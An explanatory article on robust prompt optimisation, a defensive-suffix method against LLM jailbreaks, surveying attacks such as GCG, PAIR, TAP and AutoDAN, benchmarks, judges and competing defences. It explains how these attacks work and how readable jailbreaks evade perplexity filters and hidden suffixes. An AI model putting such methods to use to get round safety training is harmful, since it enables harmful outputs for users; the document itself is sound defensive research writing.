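# Robust prompt optimisation as a defence against jailbreaks and adversarial attacks

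## From tokens that attack a model to tokens that protect it

Robust prompt optimisation defends a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, against people who try to get harmful answers out of it. The model's operator runs a search once, in advance, for a short string of tokens (the words and pieces of words that the model processes) and adds that string to every request. The string often looks like gibberish to a human reader, but it makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request, even one reworded to get round the model's training. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) named the method and introduced its best-known algorithm, RPO, in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. Researchers have also looked for prefixes, readable sentences or strings of numbers that have the same effect.

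The technique began as an attack. Since 2019, researchers have searched for strings that cause language models to make errors, and RPO uses much the same search to find strings that produce a refusal.

### Probability, refusal and the jailbreak

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next, given all the text so far. That text includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator, which the user cannot edit), the user's request, and whatever part of the answer the model has already produced. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

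$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Suppose a refusal opens with three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The probability of all three together is their product, about 0.68. Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm of this product, which is 0.38 here. It is zero when an answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. If an attacker's rewording lowers the first probability to 0.02 and leaves the other two unchanged, the negative logarithm rises to about 4.2. This quantity is called the safe loss for a refusal and the adversarial loss for a compliant answer. A defence works by lowering the safe loss, and an attack works by lowering the adversarial loss.

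A model trained only to continue text from the internet has no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add one afterwards. In the most common procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. If a user asks for help with a crime, the preferred answer is a refusal. This training shifts probabilities rather than adding a fixed rule, so different text in the prompt can shift them back.

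A jailbreak rewrites a harmful request so that a safety-trained model complies with it. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as finding any sequence of tokens that gets the model to give an answer that, according to a judge, fulfils the harmful goal. In image recognition, where much of the research on adversarial inputs has taken place, researchers usually limit how far an attacker may alter a picture. Zhou and colleagues set no such limit for text. Their attacker may add or change anything in the part of the prompt that users control, up to the maximum input length, and may switch between kinds of attack until one works.

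Common attacks differ mainly in who or what rewrites the prompt. In the oldest kind, a person writes a template, usually a role for the model to play, and inserts any harmful request into it. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, collected 58 working templates from a public website, and 57 of them gave the model an invented persona to which the usual rules did not apply. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model rewords the request, receives the target's answer and tries again. It often needs fewer than 20 attempts, according to Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey since extended to 2026. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) also uses a second model, but follows several rewordings at once and drops the unpromising ones.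 AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm that keeps the readable prompts that work best, then recombines and varies them. All of these attacks produce jailbreaks in readable natural language.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which chooses a suffix token by token without aiming for readable text. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the loss would change with a small change in the input. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so the attacker needs an open model, but the suffixes also worked on closed ones. Suffixes optimised on small open models succeeded in up to 84% of attempts on the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in only 2.1% on Claude.

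### How researchers count a successful attack

Percentages like these are attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. Every such figure depends on which requests the researchers try and who judges the responses.

Three collections of requests dominate. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, contains 500 harmful strings that the attacker tries to make the model reproduce and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. *HarmBench* (2024) is broader, with 400 text behaviours, and its first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Besides plain requests, it includes copyright cases and "contextual" requests, which embed the harmful aim in a realistic setting. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) highlights the contextual requests because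 such settings make jailbreaks substantially more successful. JailbreakBench is the smallest, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of them and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and an earlier competition. They had found that many existing collections contained duplicates and requests that no text could fulfil. They also paired each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic, so that tests can detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

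The judge matters at least as much as the list. Early work often used string matching, which counted an attack as a success if the response contained none of a set of stock refusal phrases. This rule counts a rambling or useless answer as a jailbreak. To measure how inaccurate the rule is, Chao and colleagues had six automatic judges classify 300 examples: 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples that superficially resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the 200 responses, agreeing with one another about 95% of the time.

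| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Harmless responses judged harmful | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The last column matters most for defences, because a judge that misses 61% of harmful responses will make almost any defence look good. On these 300 examples, the HarmBench classifier scored 12 points below GPT-4, although *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* rates the two as equal. Chao and colleagues traced the classifier's many false alarms to the harmless examples.

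How strong an attack appears depends on the list of requests and the judge. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GCG succeeded on 80% of the JailbreakBench requests against Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023 that had little safety training. Zou and colleagues had reported success on 99 out of 100 harmful behaviours with a Vicuna model. Chao and colleagues attributed the generally lower results for GCG to harder requests and a stricter judge. ASRs from different papers are therefore rarely directly comparable.

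### Where trigger tokens come from

The search behind GCG, and later behind RPO, goes back to Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They asked whether one fixed string could mislead a model on any input at all. Such a trigger $t$ is the solution of

$$\arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x)) \right]$$

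where $f(t;x)$ is the model's output when $t$ stands in front of the input $x$, $\tilde{y}$ is the output that the attacker wants, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model is from giving it, and the average runs over inputs from a dataset $\mathcal{T}$.

Tokens are hard to optimise because they are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. Wallace and colleagues started with a filler word repeated to the desired length. At each position, they used the gradient of the loss over a batch of inputs to estimate how substituting each other token in the vocabulary would change the loss. They then ran the model on the most promising candidates, kept the best, and repeated the process.

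In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the cases where it does, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The same words also lowered the accuracy of a model that was not used to find them. This transfer matters for defence as well, since an operator may want to use a protective string on a model whose weights are not available.

The target $\tilde{y}$ in the formula can also be a right answer. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used a variant of the search to get right answers. To find out what a model had already learned, they turned tasks into sentences with a blank for the model to fill. The search chose trigger tokens, the same ones for every input, to go between the input and the blank. The best string for getting RoBERTa, a language model of that period, to judge whether a film review was positive was "atmosphere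 alot dialogue Clone totally". RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly with this string, against 85.2% with a sensible sentence that the researchers had written. BERT, another model of the time, scored 82.3% with trigger tokens and 63.2% with a handwritten sentence.

A meaningless string, then, can bring out an ability that a model already has, and a search can find better strings than a person writes. A defence by trigger tokens depends on both of these findings. But a defensive string also has to work on inputs from people who want it to fail, whereas nobody wrote those film reviews to defeat the prompt.

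Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements there, while GCG considers replacements at every position before it makes a change. When the task was to make Vicuna output exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded on 88% of them and AutoPrompt on 25%. GCG's target is the opening words of a compliant answer, on the reasoning that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue.

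### Reminders written by hand

Meanwhile, other researchers tried to defend models with ordinary sentences. The self-reminder of Xie and colleagues puts an instruction before the user's request, telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content, and a similar one after it. It needs no training and no access to the model's weights. The test set combined the 58 templates with ten malicious instructions to make 580 prompts. The reminder reduced the ASR on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) from 67.21% to 19.34%, on GPT-4 from 20.00% to 4.65%, and on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, from 14.17% to 4.97%. On Vicuna, it reduced the ASR only from 86.69% to 69.62%. Xie and colleagues attribute this weaker result to Vicuna's training, which did not emphasise human values and so left little for the reminder to reinforce. If they are right, the same limit should apply to any defence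 that works through the prompt.

The two halves of the reminder worked better together than either did alone, and the half before the user's prompt protected better than the half after it. RPO's later use of a suffix seems slightly at odds with this result, but a finding about readable English may not hold for a string found by gradient-based search.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, thought that jailbreaks succeed because training gives a model two goals, to be helpful and to be safe, without establishing which comes first when they conflict. In their view the reminder missed this cause, since telling a model that safety matters does not establish the order either. Their prompt therefore states that safety takes priority and adds two worked examples, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful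 one with a refusal. In each example the model first writes a short note on whether the request would violate the priority. Where developers can retrain the model, they also offer a version that teaches the priority through fine-tuning.

They compared the prompt with the self-reminder on 1,000 test cases, made from 50 jailbreak prompts and 20 harmful questions. The judge was a small classifier with a reported accuracy of about 96%.

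| Model | ASR without defence | With self-reminder | With goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

Goal prioritisation did better on every model, but even in its best result on Vicuna, roughly one attempt in five still succeeded. Results also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On Vicuna-33B, the self-reminder cut the success rate of ready-made gradient-based prompts from 52.5% to 7.5%, but templates that ask the model to play several characters at once succeeded every time with or without it.

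### Turning the search round

Zhou and colleagues started from these results. To their knowledge, safety instructions in the system prompt were the only defence that helped against both hand-written and gradient-based jailbreaks, was easy to use and had little effect on ordinary use. But they objected to writing the instructions by hand, arguing that an attacker who runs GCG or AutoDAN with the instructions in place can easily break them. Xie and colleagues had tried their reminder only against two adaptive attacks that they wrote themselves, so their results don't rule this out.

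Zhou and colleagues doubted that a language model could write better instructions. In their experience, rewording improves a prompt that already works but does not discover new designs, and they thought it unlikely that any one system prompt would stop every jailbreak. This part of their case is weaker, because Xie and colleagues had already used GPT-4 to refine the self-reminder over several rounds, with a separate set of training prompts for feedback, and the refined version lowered the ASR substantially. However, the earlier work lacked a stated objective to minimise that takes the attacker's best response into account. RPO supplies one and solves it with a token search like that of GCG, in which the target is a refusal and jailbreaks have already been applied to the prompts.

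Robust prompt optimisation produces a defensive suffix, a string of trigger tokens that the operator places after the user's input. An input filter blocks a request before the model answers, whereas a suffix leaves the decision to the model. One common filter rejects gibberish by measuring perplexity, or how improbable a text is. When Chao and colleagues replayed prompts that had worked on an undefended Vicuna, this filter cut the success rate of GCG from 80% to 3% but left PAIR, whose prompts are normal English, at 69%. Unlike fine-tuning, a suffix doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can add one to another company's model. A soft prompt is also a learned addition to the input, but it consists of continuous vectors that need not correspond to any tokens, so nobody can type it into a text interface.

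"Robust prompt optimisation" can also refer to research on finding prompts that keep a model accurate when its input data differ from the data used to choose the prompt, for instance restaurant reviews instead of film reviews. That research does not involve attackers or refusals.

Zhou, Li and Wang released RPO as a preprint in January 2024, presented it at an ICLR workshop that spring, and published the final paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2024. The evidence changed between the preprint and the final paper. The preprint's main result was for Starling-7B, a small open model, on which the ASR over 20 jailbreaks fell from 84% to 8.66%. It also reported a fall from 92% to 6% on GPT-4 against GUARD, a role-playing attack that Zhou and Wang had helped to develop. The abstract of the NeurIPS version also gives 6% for GPT-4, but Zhou and colleagues now cite JailbreakBench, which did not exist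 when the preprint appeared. The abstract also reports an ASR of 0% for Llama-2, but how impressive that is depends on the attack. When Chao and colleagues tested Llama-2 with no added defence, PAIR succeeded 0% of the time and GCG 3%, while a template combined with random search succeeded 90% of the time.

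## What it means for a defence to hold

Llama-2 can withstand one attack and fail against another, so calling it robust or not robust gives a reader very little information. A claim that a defence holds can be checked only if it specifies the kinds of attack, what the attacker knows about the model and the defence, how much computation the attacker may use, and the requests and models used in the test.

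### Readable and unreadable attacks

The perplexity filter shows how differently one defence can perform against readable and unreadable attacks. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary prose scores low because each word follows plausibly from the words before it, and a string of unrelated tokens scores very high. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings scored above 1,000.

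*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set the threshold of a perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that all of those requests passed. On five small open models, the filter caught at least 99% of GCG's prompts. It also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it scored short stretches of text separately, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for an operator to reject outright.

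*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PAT, which searches for a defensive prefix much as RPO searches for a suffix. The paper also tests a perplexity filter against five attacks on Vicuna-7B, including ICA, which puts a few examples of compliance into the prompt.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | ASR without defence | ASR with perplexity filter |
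|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 72% |
| ICA | 56% | 56% |
| PAIR | 79% | 79% |
| TAP | 55% | 55% |
| Average | 70.8% | 52.4% |

The filter stopped every unreadable prompt and had no effect on the readable ones. Pratap and colleagues found the same with newer models. They collected 100 readable jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 trials.

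Other defences are also weak against readable jailbreaks, for different reasons. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix can push the ASR below 1%. Their defence therefore makes random changes to several copies of each prompt and follows the majority of the responses. But typing errors leave a role-playing scenario intact, and in the tests by Pratap and colleagues the random changes raised the ASR of readable jailbreaks. They also tested erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and examines what remains. The ASR was the same however many tokens it deleted, since these prompts have no separate harmful string to remove.

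But automated attacks can also produce readable prompts. The table above shows that the perplexity filter misses both PAIR and AutoDAN, although Pratap and colleagues group them with GCG because they think all three leave unusual statistical traces. Automated searches have since become better at producing plausible text. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), optimised prompts had average perplexities between 44 and 105 on four open models. A filter that let through 90% of ordinary user requests would have needed thresholds between 245 and 536, well above those averages.

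### An attacker who may try everything

Different attacks get past different defences, so a sensible attacker tries several. A defence has multi-attack robustness if few harmful requests succeed with at least one attack from a given set. This is stricter than requiring a low attack success rate (ASR) for each attack separately.

Let $\mathrm{JB}(r)$ be 1 if a judge finds the response $r$ harmful and 0 otherwise, as in the notation of Robey and colleagues. Over $n$ requests $G_1, \dots, G_n$, a single attack $a$ has the success rate

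$$\mathrm{ASR}_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(a(G_j))\big)$$

An attacker who may use every attack in a set $A$, and who stops at the first success, has the rate

$$\mathrm{ASR}_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{a \in A}\, \mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(a(G_j))\big)$$

The maximum is inside the sum, so a request counts against the defence if any attack succeeds on it. The combined rate is at least that of the strongest single attack and at most the sum of the individual attacks' rates.

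Suppose three attacks each succeed on 10 out of 100 requests. If they all succeed on the same 10, an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 10% of requests. If they succeed on different requests, the combined rate is 30%. If their successes are independent, it is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%. Real attacks are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are easier than others for every attack. Finding the combined rate requires recording each attack's result on each request.

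Zhou and colleagues let the attacker switch between jailbreaks and say they aim for multi-attack robustness, but their tables report each attack separately. In the preprint, the four attacks used to optimise the suffix had success rates of 4%, 20%, 0% and 0% against the defended Starling-7B, an average of 6%. The test set had 50 requests, so one attack succeeded on two and another on ten. An attacker who tried all four would have succeeded on 10 to 12 requests, or 20% to 24%, depending on how much those requests overlapped.

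The average becomes even less informative as the number of attacks grows. The preprint's headline average of 8.66% over 20 jailbreaks is compatible with a combined rate anywhere from 8.66% to 100%. If the successes were independent, the combined rate would be at least 84%. The actual rate is probably lower, but the average doesn't show by how much.

An average can also make a defence that stops only one attack look more effective than it is. In the table above, the perplexity filter lowers the average success rate from 70.8% to 52.4%, but an attacker who starts with PAIR still succeeds 79% of the time.

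The idea of multi-attack robustness comes from image recognition, where researchers measure "union accuracy", the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a set. According to *RAMP* (2024), training on the average of several attacks preserves accuracy on unaltered pictures but gives worse union accuracy than training on the strongest attack for each picture. However, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that simple versions of both strategies do not necessarily minimise the worst case.

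A set of attacks also leaves out combinations of those attacks. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) tested image models trained to withstand either small pixel changes or slight rotations and shifts. Attacks that mixed the two could still be stronger than either alone. Attacks on text are easier to combine than attacks on images, because an attacker can put one after another in the same prompt. The attack that defeated Llama-2 combined a template with random search in this way.

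### Which requests and which model

A defence can score perfectly on a small test set and still fail against some attacks. If an attack fails on all 50 test requests, its true success rate on similar requests could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation also assumes the test requests resemble those that real attackers make.

How well a defence works depends on the model as much as on the requests. Mo and colleagues tested the self-reminder of Xie and colleagues against the same five attacks on two models. It reduced the average ASR from 32.6% to 1.4% on Llama-2-7B but left all five rates exactly the same on Vicuna-7B. The identical rates are odd, and Xie and colleagues had measured a modest reduction on Vicuna, but both experiments found much weaker protection on that model.

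### What the attacker knows

A static attack is a prompt fixed in advance, such as a template copied from a website. In a transferred attack, the attacker optimises a prompt on a different model, or on the same model without the defence, then uses it on the defended model. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account.

A defence that stops attacks optimised without it may fail against attacks optimised with it in place. In the RPO preprint, Zhou and colleagues found that the self-reminder cut the ASR of GCG on Starling-7B from 86% to 12% when the attacker had optimised the suffixes under a generic system prompt. When GCG ran with the reminder in place, its ASR was 80%. A GCG suffix depends on the exact text around it, so almost any sentence added after the suffix was optimised might disrupt it. Resistance to transferred GCG suffixes is therefore weak evidence for a defence that adds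 text to the prompt.

Papers do not use the word "adaptive" consistently. The attacker in the preprint's adaptive test has seen other suffixes that RPO produced, but not the one in use. Zhou and colleagues report that GCG and AutoDAN could break any particular suffix, but that the resulting jailbreaks did not work against other suffixes. By the definitions used here, the attack in this test is a transferred attack rather than an adaptive one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that running a standard algorithm such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence is not properly adaptive either.

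How far an attacker can adapt depends on their access. An attacker with white-box access knows the weights and the whole defence, and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and observe what comes back. Nasr and colleagues distinguish services that return token probabilities from those that return only text, since an attacker can use the probabilities to see how close a failed attempt came. Grey-box access lies in between, with some important part hidden. Mo and colleagues also use "grey-box" to describe experiments in which the defender has the model's weights, so a reader cannot tell from their label alone what the attacker knew.

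### How much the attacker may spend

Jain and colleagues see little point in requiring an attack on a chatbot to look normal, because nobody inspects the input, and the maximum prompt length is too long to constrain attackers. They propose instead to limit the number of times the attacker may run the model. GCG takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each, which makes about 256,000 runs for one short suffix. Jain and colleagues estimate that this takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image model. If attackers have limited computation, a defence that greatly increases the amount they need is useful even when it can eventually be broken.

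Nasr and colleagues reject such a limit on the attacker's resources because they want to know whether a defence works, which they treat as separate from how hard it is to break. Cryptography also relies on attackers having limited resources, but breaking it would take more computation than any existing technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day offers no comparable protection. The attacker may also need to do this work only once, because anyone can copy a jailbreak that works on many requests.

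A defence that holds within an attack budget may also do so only because current search methods are weak. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that GCG struggled to produce suffixes that were both effective and low in perplexity, and they thought that evading a perplexity filter might prove difficult. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) then reported that a token search adapted to such a filter succeeded against the safety-trained Llama-2-7B, although the filter had not become weaker. RPO depends on the attack search and its budget in a similar way, because it runs attacks such as GCG only until they break the current defensive suffix or use up a fixed budget.

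### The dispute over secrecy

Mo and colleagues argue that a company hosting a model can hide both the weights and the defence, since it can monitor inputs and outputs and add a prefix that users never see. They treat robustness against an attacker who knows everything as an ideal that is often too demanding, and conclude that research should focus on grey-box robustness, where the key parts of the defence are hidden.

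Jain and colleagues had made almost the same argument a year earlier and had given further reasons. Many open models have little safety training to protect. If a model does have it, an attacker with the weights can remove it by fine-tuning and does not need a jailbreak.

The point about fine-tuning is sound, but it concerns only the weights. An outsider who learns the text of a hosted model's suffix cannot fine-tune the model, but can prepare attacks against the suffix, perhaps on a similar open model. White-box access includes knowledge of both the weights and the suffix, and the fine-tuning point justifies disregarding only knowledge of the weights.

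Nasr and colleagues point out that attackers act after the operator has chosen a defence and can adapt to it, so the defence's worst case depends on the strongest attacker who understands it. If a test hides the design from attackers or limits their computing power, a low attack success rate may reflect those restrictions more than the defence. They add that variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken image-recognition defences published at leading conferences. They conclude that researchers should assume attackers know the design and have ample computing power, a principle they trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

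This conclusion does not require the attacker to have the weights, and Nasr and colleagues include attackers who see only the model's text. The two sides are therefore closer than the labels "white-box" and "grey-box" suggest. They differ on whether to treat the text of a suffix as part of the design, which an attacker may know, or more like a password, which must stay secret.

The best argument for keeping the suffix secret is that Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key. An operator can publish the RPO algorithm, keep one suffix private and search for a new one if it leaks. Zhou and colleagues rely on this option when they argue that RPO can produce many effective suffixes. The operator of a hosted service can also limit queries and close suspicious accounts, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power may get only a limited number of attempts.

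However, a wrong guess at a good password reveals nothing, whereas an attacker can learn from a model's answers which rewordings come closer to working, and so improve a prompt without seeing the suffix. Nasr and colleagues tested this on MELON, which defends against malicious instructions hidden in the material a model processes and relies on a prompt unknown to the attacker. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy made a fairly small difference. Their reinforcement-learning attack, which uses scores as feedback to improve its prompts, succeeded 98% of the time against RPO.

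Secrecy seems to have mattered more for PAT. Mo and colleagues found that GCG's attack success rate on Vicuna-7B was 1% when the attacker did not know the defence, and 23% when the attacker had both the defence and the weights. That is still far below the 92% for the unprotected model, although a stronger attack might push the 23% higher.

Nasr and colleagues have the better case for a published method. The code for PAT is public, and an operator who copies a string from a public release cannot keep it secret. Secrecy may still help a particular service, and researchers can measure how much by testing once with the string hidden from the attacker and once with it known. If they report only the hidden-string result, readers cannot tell how much protection would remain after a leak.

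### Four hard cases

A suffix that blocks every known jailbreak template but no new one holds only against a list of static attacks. That has some practical value, since many people copy jailbreaks instead of inventing them, and Mo and colleagues cite a handwritten one that circulated for more than 240 days. But an operator could get much the same protection from a blocklist of known templates. Nasr and colleagues also warn that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

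A suffix that works only while it is secret holds in the grey-box sense until it leaks. The model receives the suffix with every request, so a user may obtain it by getting the model to repeat its input. The operator then has to notice the leak and switch to a suffix that the attacker's prompts don't defeat. The RPO preprint provides some evidence that a replacement would work, but none that operators would notice the leak in time.

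A suffix can also lower the ASR to zero by making all answers useless. Robey and colleagues exclude this case by requiring "non-conservatism", because a model that never answers is safe but has no purpose. The ASR alone does not show the problem, so a claim of robustness also needs a measurement on harmless requests. In tests by Mo and colleagues on Vicuna-7B, SmoothLLM cut the average ASR from 70.8% to 24.8% but also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 51.2 to 39.3. A suffix that spoils only the answers to harmful requests still counts as a defence, because it prevents the harm even though the model does not refuse.

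Finally, a model may begin by agreeing to a harmful request and then write nothing harmful. Some researchers check only for the target opening and would count this as a successful attack. The RPO preprint reports the share of harmful instructions that the model "accepted", as judged by hand, which leaves it unclear whether this case would count. If an attack must obtain harmful content to succeed, this one fails, but an attack succeeds when the model opens with a refusal and then supplies the content. Both cases matter for RPO and GCG because each search optimises the probability of certain words and can reach its target without changing whether the full answer is harmful.

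## The objective and the token search, step by step

Zhou and colleagues write the defender's task as an optimisation problem with two losses, in which the attacker's problem is nested inside the defender's.

### Two losses

Let $\hat{x}$ be a harmful request in plain words, $\tilde{x}$ a jailbroken version of it, and $s$ the defensive suffix. The adversarial loss and the safe loss are

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde{x}, s) = -\log p(y^{\star} \mid \tilde{x}, s)$$

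$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{safe}}(\tilde{x}, s) = -\log p(y' \mid \tilde{x}, s)$$

where $y^{\star}$ is a compliant answer and $y'$ is a refusal. Zhou and colleagues define both answers through a "latent reward model", an idealised score for how well an answer matches human preferences. The compliant answer $y^{\star}$ is the one with the lowest score, and the refusal $y'$ is the one with the highest. Nobody can find either of them exactly, because that would mean scoring every possible text. A working search needs fixed target strings, and both GCG and RPO use the opening words of an answer.

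Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting the opening of an answer rather than the whole answer. A model could fulfil the same harmful request with many different texts, so choosing one as the target would be arbitrary. A complete answer would also fit only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many. A single word would be too short a target, because an attack could make "Sure" more probable just by changing the subject, and the model would then answer a harmless question. They therefore chose an opening that agrees to help and repeats the request.

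Refusals are easier to target because they resemble one another. A model declines to help with fraud in much the same words as it declines to help with burglary, which Zhou and colleagues give as a reason why gradient-based search suits the defender. But the safe loss measures only one wording. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 to the target refusal and 0.6 to a refusal worded differently, its safe loss is 1.2, although it refuses nine times out of ten.

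The logarithm introduces another gap between the loss and what the model does. Raising the probability of refusal from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers the safe loss by 4.6, yet the model still almost never refuses. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the loss by only 0.7 but greatly reduces the attack success rate (ASR). A search that sums losses over several prompts can therefore make a lot of apparent progress on prompts where the defence still fails.

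### The nested objective

The attacker chooses, from a set $\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})$ of possible rewritings, the one that makes compliance most probable with the suffix in place:

$$\tilde{x}^{*}(s) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(\hat{x})} \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde{x}, s)$$

The operator chooses the suffix that makes refusal most probable on the prompts that result. For $m$ training requests, the objective is

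$$\min_{s} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{safe}}\big(\tilde{x}^{*}_j(s),\, s\big)$$

The published formula minimises the safe loss of the attacker's best prompt but leaves out the suffix $s$, which only the accompanying text and algorithm identify as the part the operator may change. Writing $s$ into the formula makes clear that it affects both how probable a refusal is on a given prompt and which prompt the attacker would choose. Xie and colleagues refined their self-reminder on a fixed set of prompts, so their procedure accounted for only the first effect.

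Zhou and colleagues' search solves a much smaller problem than their formula describes. In the formula, $\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})$ contains every rewriting that fits within the maximum prompt length, but the search uses only a few known attacks. The objective doesn't determine whether a suffix found against those attacks also protects against the rest. Zhou and colleagues address that question with a generalisation theorem and tests on unseen attacks.

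The objective is also less strict than the phrase "worst case" suggests. The search considers one strong attack for each request and then adds up the losses across requests, so a suffix can do well on 24 requests, fail on the 25th, and still have the lowest total.

The objective also contains no harmless requests, so a suffix that made the model refuse everything would have a very low safe loss. PAT, which Mo and colleagues also modelled on adversarial training, adds a term for harmless requests to prevent this.

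### How this differs from adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence in image recognition and, according to Zhou and colleagues, the one with the best experimental record. Developers attack the model during training and adjust its weights $\theta$ so that it classifies the altered pictures correctly:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x + \delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

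Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image $x$, and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker tries to raise the same loss that the developers try to lower. If the loss is low for the worst change, it is at least as low for every other change the attacker could have made.

Zhou and colleagues also call their objective "minimax", but it does not have this property. The attacker lowers the adversarial loss and the operator lowers the safe loss, so a low safe loss on the prompt that most favours compliance doesn't limit the safe loss on any other prompt.

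The two formulations would coincide if a model could give only one fixed refusal or one fixed compliant answer. The two probabilities would then add up to one, so the prompt that makes compliance most probable would also make refusal least probable. Real models can also begin with many other outputs, such as a clarifying question, a compliant answer in different words, a greeting in a persona's voice, or nonsense. When these take up some of the probability, an attack can make refusal very unlikely without having the lowest adversarial loss.

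The following numbers are invented. They show two candidate suffixes, A and B, against three attacks on one request.

| Attack | Safe loss with A | Adversarial loss with A | Safe loss with B | Adversarial loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play template | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Rewording by another model | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| GCG suffix | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average safe loss | 0.8 | | 0.9 | |
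| Highest safe loss | 2.1 | | 1.0 | |

An operator who minimises the average safe loss chooses A (0.8, against 0.9 for B), while one who minimises the loss under the worst attack chooses B (1.0, against 2.1 for A). At these worst-case losses, the model gives the target refusal at least 37% of the time with B, but only 12% of the time with A under the GCG suffix.

A is the better choice under the RPO objective. With A in place, the rewording has the lowest adversarial loss, 1.8, and its safe loss is 0.2. With B in place, the attacker prefers the role-play template, whose safe loss is 0.8. The comparison does not include the GCG suffix, although A does worst against it.

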